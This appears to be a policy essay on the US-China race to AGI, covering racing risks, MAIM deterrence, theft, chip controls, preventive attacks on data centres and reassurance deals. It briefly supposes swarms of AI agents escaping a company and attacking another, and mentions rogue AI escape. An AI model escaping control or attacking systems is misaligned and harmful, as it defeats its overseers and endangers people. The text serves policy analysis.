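One objection is that overwhelming power may matter more than the character of the country that holds it. American institutions developed when presidents needed other people's cooperation, and nobody knows how well they would work if presidents no longer needed it. This is a reason to be less confident in America, but not to expect it to do as badly as China, because even weakened courts and contested elections would constrain a leader more than having neither.

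A stronger objection is that racing changes the odds. Suppose that without a race the United States has a 60% chance of ending up ahead, and that racing raises this to 80%. Suppose also that Americans would lose the power to remove their rulers in 90% of the cases where China led, and in 10% of the cases where America led without racing, but in 30% where it raced. The overall chance of losing that power is then the same either way:

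- without racing: 0.6 × 10% + 0.4 × 90% = 42%
- with racing: 0.8 × 30% + 0.2 × 90% = 42%

These numbers are invented, but they show that a person can think China would be nine times as dangerous and still have no reason to race. If racing raised the danger at home to only 20%, the second total would fall to 34%, and racing would be worth it.

The 90% figure is the most doubtful. It depends on the concentration of power in Beijing extending to Americans, which would require China to have a decisive strategic advantage. If a Chinese lead only eroded American influence, Xi would still have unchecked power in China, but Americans would continue to choose their own government. Replacing 90% with 10% reduces the total to 10% without racing and 26% with it.

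Seizing power at home is also much easier than conquering a rival. A president who wanted to stay in office illegally would start with command of the army and would not have to find submarines or shoot down missiles. AI good enough for such a takeover could arrive years before AI that could disarm a nuclear power, and it could arrive in America even if China were seven months ahead.

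## What the side that falls behind can do

Suppose a Chinese laboratory builds AGI in March and American laboratories expect to match it in October. The lead is decisive only if everything the United States tries in those seven months fails or comes too late. It permanently weakens American power only if the United States also fails to recover over the following years. When Washington starts preparing matters a lot, because a response that takes effect in a day may need years of preparation. The times in this table are rough estimates, based partly on cases such as Stuxnet and the chip controls.

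| Response | Preparation | Time to take effect |
|---|---|---|
| Copying published models | Almost none | Days |
| Stealing an unpublished model | Years, to recruit insiders or get into networks | Days, if enough chips are ready to run it |
| Denying chips and other inputs | About a year, to bring allies along | Years, because China's existing chips keep working |
| Sabotage | Months or years, to get into the right systems | Days, though the damage may last only weeks |
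| Bombing data centres | Weeks, with good intelligence | Days, and rebuilding takes a year or more |
| Coalition with allies | Years | Years |
| Agreement with China | Years, if each side wants to verify it | As soon as both sides comply |

### Copying and stealing

If China's best model were open-weight, American companies could run it within days. But a laboratory with a large lead would probably stop publishing its models. It could also refuse to sell access to Americans, which would make distillation much harder. CNAS advises Washington to prepare to reverse engineer or steal AGI technology if China gets it first.

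The United States could run about 11 times as many copies of a stolen Chinese model as China, because its chips give it 11 times as much compute. Theft might therefore put the United States ahead of China rather than just level with it.

In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, the AI policy researchers Wildeford and Delaney give theft as one reason to doubt that the first country with superintelligence would dominate the world. They mean theft by China, which they think could very likely steal an American model if it wanted to. American spies might find it harder to steal a Chinese one. China killed or imprisoned some 18 to 20 of the CIA's sources between 2010 and 2012, according to the New York Times, and replacing such a network takes years.

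Theft also works less well during an intelligence explosion. If the leader's research is running ten times faster than normal, a model that takes two weeks to steal and set up is behind by almost five months of normal progress.

### Denying inputs and working with allies

Cutting off a laboratory's chip supply after it has built AGI would limit how many copies it could run the following year, but would not stop the copies already running on the chips it has. In RAND's simulations, cutting off chips late rarely prevented an extreme economic gap once an intelligence explosion was under way.

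Denying a rival technology also takes time to arrange. After Washington restricted chip-making equipment in October 2022, Japan's matching rules took effect the following July and the Dutch ones in September. Both governments were friendly and largely agreed with the policy. They might be slower to join if China had the best AI and was offering to share it.

Allies are more useful against gradual erosion than against a sudden attack, because the mines, magnet factories and shipyards the United States could build with them would take years.

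### Mutual assured AI malfunction

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect a standoff in which the threat of sabotage holds both sides back. They call it "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. Other governments would have a reason to disable a superintelligence project whether they expected its owner to control the AI or to lose control of it.

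They suggest that governments would escalate in steps:

1. spying on AI developers' messages, devices and buildings
2. secretly stealing models, spoiling training runs or making chips fail more often
3. openly attacking data centres or their power stations with cyberweapons
4. physically attacking the same targets
5. threatening or attacking things that have nothing to do with AI

A developer might not realise that someone had hacked its training run, because training often goes wrong anyway. Hendrycks and his co-authors think physical attacks would probably be unnecessary.

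The threat applies only to attempts at domination, so companies could still sell chatbots. The clearest sign of such an attempt would be what Hendrycks and colleagues call an "intelligence recursion", in which AI research is done entirely by AI. In their example, a laboratory runs 10,000 copies of an AI researcher, each working about 100 times as fast as a person.

They want both governments to make the steps of escalation clear in advance, so that neither mistakes a cyberattack for the start of a war. They also want data centres built far from cities, inspections, and an understanding that neither side will fortify its data centres. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted a similar vulnerability in 1972, when they agreed to limit missile defences. Burying a data centre would be difficult anyway. They estimate that an underground one would take three to five times as long to build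 as an ordinary one, and that the whole project could cost several hundred billion dollars.

If the United States fell behind, it could use Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), the threat to sabotage a rival's AI projects, to stop China from gaining a decisive lead without having better AI itself. MAIM would do little about a gradual erosion of American power, because Washington could hardly justify bombing a data centre over sales of cheap Chinese software to countries such as Kenya.

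### Whether anyone would know when to attack

Satellites detect nuclear missile launches, and everyone knows what a launch means. Wildeford and Delaney point out that nothing in AI development is so clear. Progress comes in small steps, and no single step seems worth a war. Amodei has already reported that AI is helping to build its successors, and no government is known to have sabotaged Anthropic in response.

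David Abecassis makes a related objection in *Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants an international halt to the most advanced AI development. He thinks a government that waited until AI was doing all the research might have too little time to react. Developers often can't predict what their next model will be able to do, and foreign spies know less than they do. Inspections would help, but Hendrycks and his co-authors expect the threat of sabotage to make rivals agree to them. Abecassis calls this circular, because a government would need the inspections to know when to carry out the threat.

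If Graylin is right that neither government knew much about DeepSeek's work before January 2025, the company's rise supports the worry that Washington might fail to notice a small Chinese laboratory approaching AGI.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that most projections give months or years between full automation of AI research and superintelligence. They also argue that deterrence doesn't need precise red lines. American generals have said they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, without saying how destructive it would have to be, and nobody has shut down the American power grid. This is a good answer about red lines but a poor one about detection, because everyone would notice if the grid went down, while a government may not know about the research it needs to respond to.

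### Whether sabotage would stop the leader

Wildeford and Delaney doubt that sabotage would achieve much, since the leader could rebuild its data centres or move the training elsewhere. Some Chinese companies already train models in South-East Asia, and attacking those data centres would mean attacking a third country. Abecassis notes that even Stuxnet probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. In the war games he has seen, the United States and China often sabotaged each other's AI projects, which slowed both sides without stopping either, though he admits that the sample is small.

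Slowing the leader may not be enough for the other side to catch up. Suppose China is six months ahead and American hackers make its progress 20% slower. If American progress continues as before, the United States catches up after 30 months. If Chinese hackers slow American laboratories by the same amount, the United States doesn't catch up.

Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr raised another problem in a 2025 paper on stability in AI competition. Hendrycks and Khoja quote them as saying that the loss from halting a project is "essentially the same" as the loss from having a rival destroy it. That gives the leader little reason to halt. If it expects sabotage to succeed 90% of the time, it still has a 10% chance of completing the project if it carries on, and no chance if it stops.

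The attack would have to do further damage to make stopping worthwhile for the leader. Suppose superintelligence is worth 100 to the leader and sabotage works 90% of the time. The remaining 10% chance of getting superintelligence is worth 10, so a successful attack would have to do a little over 11 in other damage. If sabotage works only half the time, the other damage has to exceed 100. This is why Abecassis thinks the threat would have to extend to things other than AI, which would make it much more dangerous. Some of the damage could come from losing the billions of dollars the leader had already spent, but a government that expects to dominate the world would probably accept that loss.

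Hendrycks and Khoja reply that sabotage could be useful even if the leader carried on, because the leader would have to spend money on protection and the delay would give both governments more time to negotiate. They also argue that critics are wrong to compare MAIM with nuclear retaliation, because a saboteur acts before an attack and doesn't need to survive one. Their strongest argument is the one about delay. A country that is seven months behind needs to hold the leader back for only about seven months, so sabotage may work better as a way to catch up than as a deterrent.

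However, the leader could threaten to retaliate. If American hackers damaged Chinese data centres, Chinese hackers could attack American ones, and the United States has many more of them. The United States would then have to decide whether closing the gap was worth the damage to its own economy.

### When preventive attack becomes likely

In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) consider what might lead a country to start a war over AGI. They conclude that war is unlikely in absolute terms, and that a country is more likely to attack to keep its monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from getting one. They repeat the second finding in a revised version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*.

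Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark's newsletter, *Import AI 430* (2025), quotes researchers who think four things matter most to whether the side falling behind would attack: how the balance of power will shift, how well an attack would work, what the attacker would lose by it, and whether conflict with the rival seems inevitable anyway. The danger is greatest if leaders expect advanced AI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect rapid change and a lasting advantage for whoever develops it first.

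At least two of these considerations would give an American president reason not to attack if China were pulling ahead. Bombing data centres would probably only delay China, and China could retaliate with nuclear weapons. Jacob Stokes of CNAS nevertheless includes strikes on Chinese data centres among the extreme actions Washington might have to consider, though he notes the risk of a general war.

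The idea of attacking a rival's data centres is less far-fetched than it was, because Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain in March 2026. But neither country has nuclear weapons, and neither did Iraq when Israel bombed its reactor in 1981. The Kennedy and Johnson administrations considered attacking China's nuclear programme before its first test in 1964 and decided against it, even though China could not yet have retaliated with nuclear weapons.

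The finding about monopolies suggests that a lagging United States would be more likely to suffer a preventive attack than to launch one. The risk of an attack would be greatest just before it caught up. If American spies stole China's AGI, for example, Beijing might have only a few weeks to destroy the data centres that could run the stolen copy.

Burdette and Demelash recommend spreading out and strengthening data centres so that attacking them would achieve less. Frelinger and Mueller likewise propose making the whole AI industry harder to disrupt. This conflicts with MAIM, which relies on each side's data centres staying vulnerable. Stronger data centres would protect the United States while it caught up, but if China strengthened its own, Washington would have less chance of stopping a Chinese attempt at domination. Washington would also find it hard to call China's fortification aggressive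 while defending its own as stabilising.

### Why a leader's promises are hard to believe

China could lower the risk of an American attack by convincing Washington that it would not use its lead to threaten the survival of the United States. Patell and Guest study the reverse case, in which the United States leads and wants to reassure its rivals, but China would face most of the same difficulties.

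Governments usually show that they are sincere by making a sacrifice that an insincere government would refuse to make. That is hard here. Suppose a peaceful Chinese government values avoiding a war at 10. An aggressive one also values that at 10, but it values dominating the United States later at 50, so it gains 60 in total. If Beijing gives up 8 as a gesture of goodwill, Washington can't tell which kind of government it is dealing with, because both would make that sacrifice.

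A deposit that Beijing loses only if it attacks would work better. A deposit of 70 would make domination a bad deal even for the aggressive government. But if AI then made China ten times richer, losing the deposit might hurt no more than losing 7 does today. Patell and Guest suggest using computer chips as the deposit. The leader would keep some of its chips in a country it did not control and use them over the internet. That country could seize or destroy the chips if the leader attacked. The leader might try to take them back by force, but it would then have to attack two places at once.

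Public promises are easier to make but weaker, because a dominant country needs others' trust less and its leaders may change. Patell and Guest think the United States could make its promises more believable by giving Congress more say over first strikes. China has no independent legislature that could play that role, and Xi has already broken his public assurance about the islands in the South China Sea.

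China could reassure Washington most fully by building AI that refused to help attack another country. Engineers don't know how to guarantee such refusals, and the guarantee would have to cover every later model the AI helped to build. Washington would also need to know that China had no secret AI without the restriction.

Patell and Guest are more hopeful about realistic cases, in which nobody is sure that domination is possible or that the leader wants it. In those cases, a promise only has to make an attack somewhat less attractive. It also may not have to last long. If the United States is seven months behind, seven months of Chinese restraint might be enough.

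### Agreement and the US-China dialogue

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use a simple game to show why people who favour racing expect an agreement to fail. The first number in each cell is what the United States gets, and the second is what China gets.

| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| United States holds back | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| United States races | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

The United States does better by racing whatever China does, and the same is true for China. Both therefore race and get a payoff of 2, although each would get 3 if both held back. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reject these numbers because racing also endangers the winner. If the risk of losing control lowers the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 2, and for racing together from 2 to 1, the United States should hold back when it thinks China is more than 50% likely to do the same. Inspections could raise that probability,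 so an agreement depends heavily on them.

*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) also finds that shared and growing risks could make cooperation possible. An article for the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, argues instead that countries will race despite a high risk of extinction, because they share the risk but only the winner gets the prize. This follows if the winner's advantage lasts almost forever, as the article assumes. If followers usually catch up within months, the prize is much smaller and countries have less reason to accept the risk.

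Countries need a lot of warning to reach an agreement. American and Soviet negotiators took two and a half years to finish the arms treaties of 1972, and they could use satellites to count missiles. Satellites can count data centres too, but they can't show what the chips inside are doing. Patell and Guest cite an estimate that chips able to enforce limits on their own use may be several years away. The best time to agree is before either side has AGI, because neither knows then who will win, and a country that already has AGI has less to gain from accepting limits.

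So far, the United States and China have agreed mainly to talk about AI. Trump and Xi discussed it in Beijing in May 2026 and told their officials to set up a channel for further talks. After they met again in September, Washington announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", Axios reported. Beijing's statement called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The next exchange was due by November. The announcements did not commit either country to limits on its AI or inspections of its data centres.

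The incident channel could still be useful. If a swarm of AI agents escaped from an American company and attacked a Chinese one, Beijing might mistake the attack for the start of a sabotage campaign. A quick explanation could prevent retaliation, especially if Washington could prove it.

### What each view implies

Participants in RAND's *Infinite Potential*, an exercise about the arrival of AGI, disagreed about how to respond, partly because they disagreed about what a lead was worth. Those who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity wanted to slow China down or speed up American progress, while those more worried about safety were willing to give up some of America's advantage for an understanding with Beijing.

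Someone who expects a sudden blow has reason to make large sacrifices now. Chip controls, a faster American programme and a treaty all make sense on this view, provided they take effect before China has AGI. So do several of CNAS's recommendations, such as keeping American technology out of China's AI industry, tracking progress toward AGI and preparing to steal it. But Burdette and Demelash's findings imply that this view is dangerous if leaders on both sides hold it, because believing that a lead will be decisive makes an attack more tempting.

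Someone who expects a Chinese lead to erode American power gradually may value a new magnet factory more than a few extra points on an AI benchmark. Washington should help American businesses adopt AI, work with allies to secure supply chains, and offer other countries an alternative to Chinese systems. It should also protect civil liberties at home, which an AI race can endanger. CNAS's proposals to limit authoritarian digital infrastructure and cushion AI's effects on society fit this approach.

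People who think a Chinese lead is not the main danger disagree about what to do. Ding's theory supports training ordinary engineers and spreading AI through American workplaces. RAND (2026) similarly treats adoption as one of five separate AI races, and argues that the value of AI depends on the benefit left after accidents and misuse. Those who fear losing control of AI want to slow down, preferably together with China. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes mutual restraint, reassurance and resilience instead of threats to attack.

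Some policies suit all three views. Better security at American laboratories would protect a lead, keep dangerous models away from criminals and make it harder for a rogue AI to escape. Other policies would address one concern but worsen another. A single secret national project might reach AGI sooner, but it would concentrate power at home and leave outsiders less able to check the AI's safety. A long American pause would give safety researchers time, but China could take the lead if it didn't pause too.

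CNAS advises Washington to balance its near-term and long-term bets on AI. This is hard because mines, alliances and inspection systems take years to build, and Washington would have to start on them before it knew which view was right.
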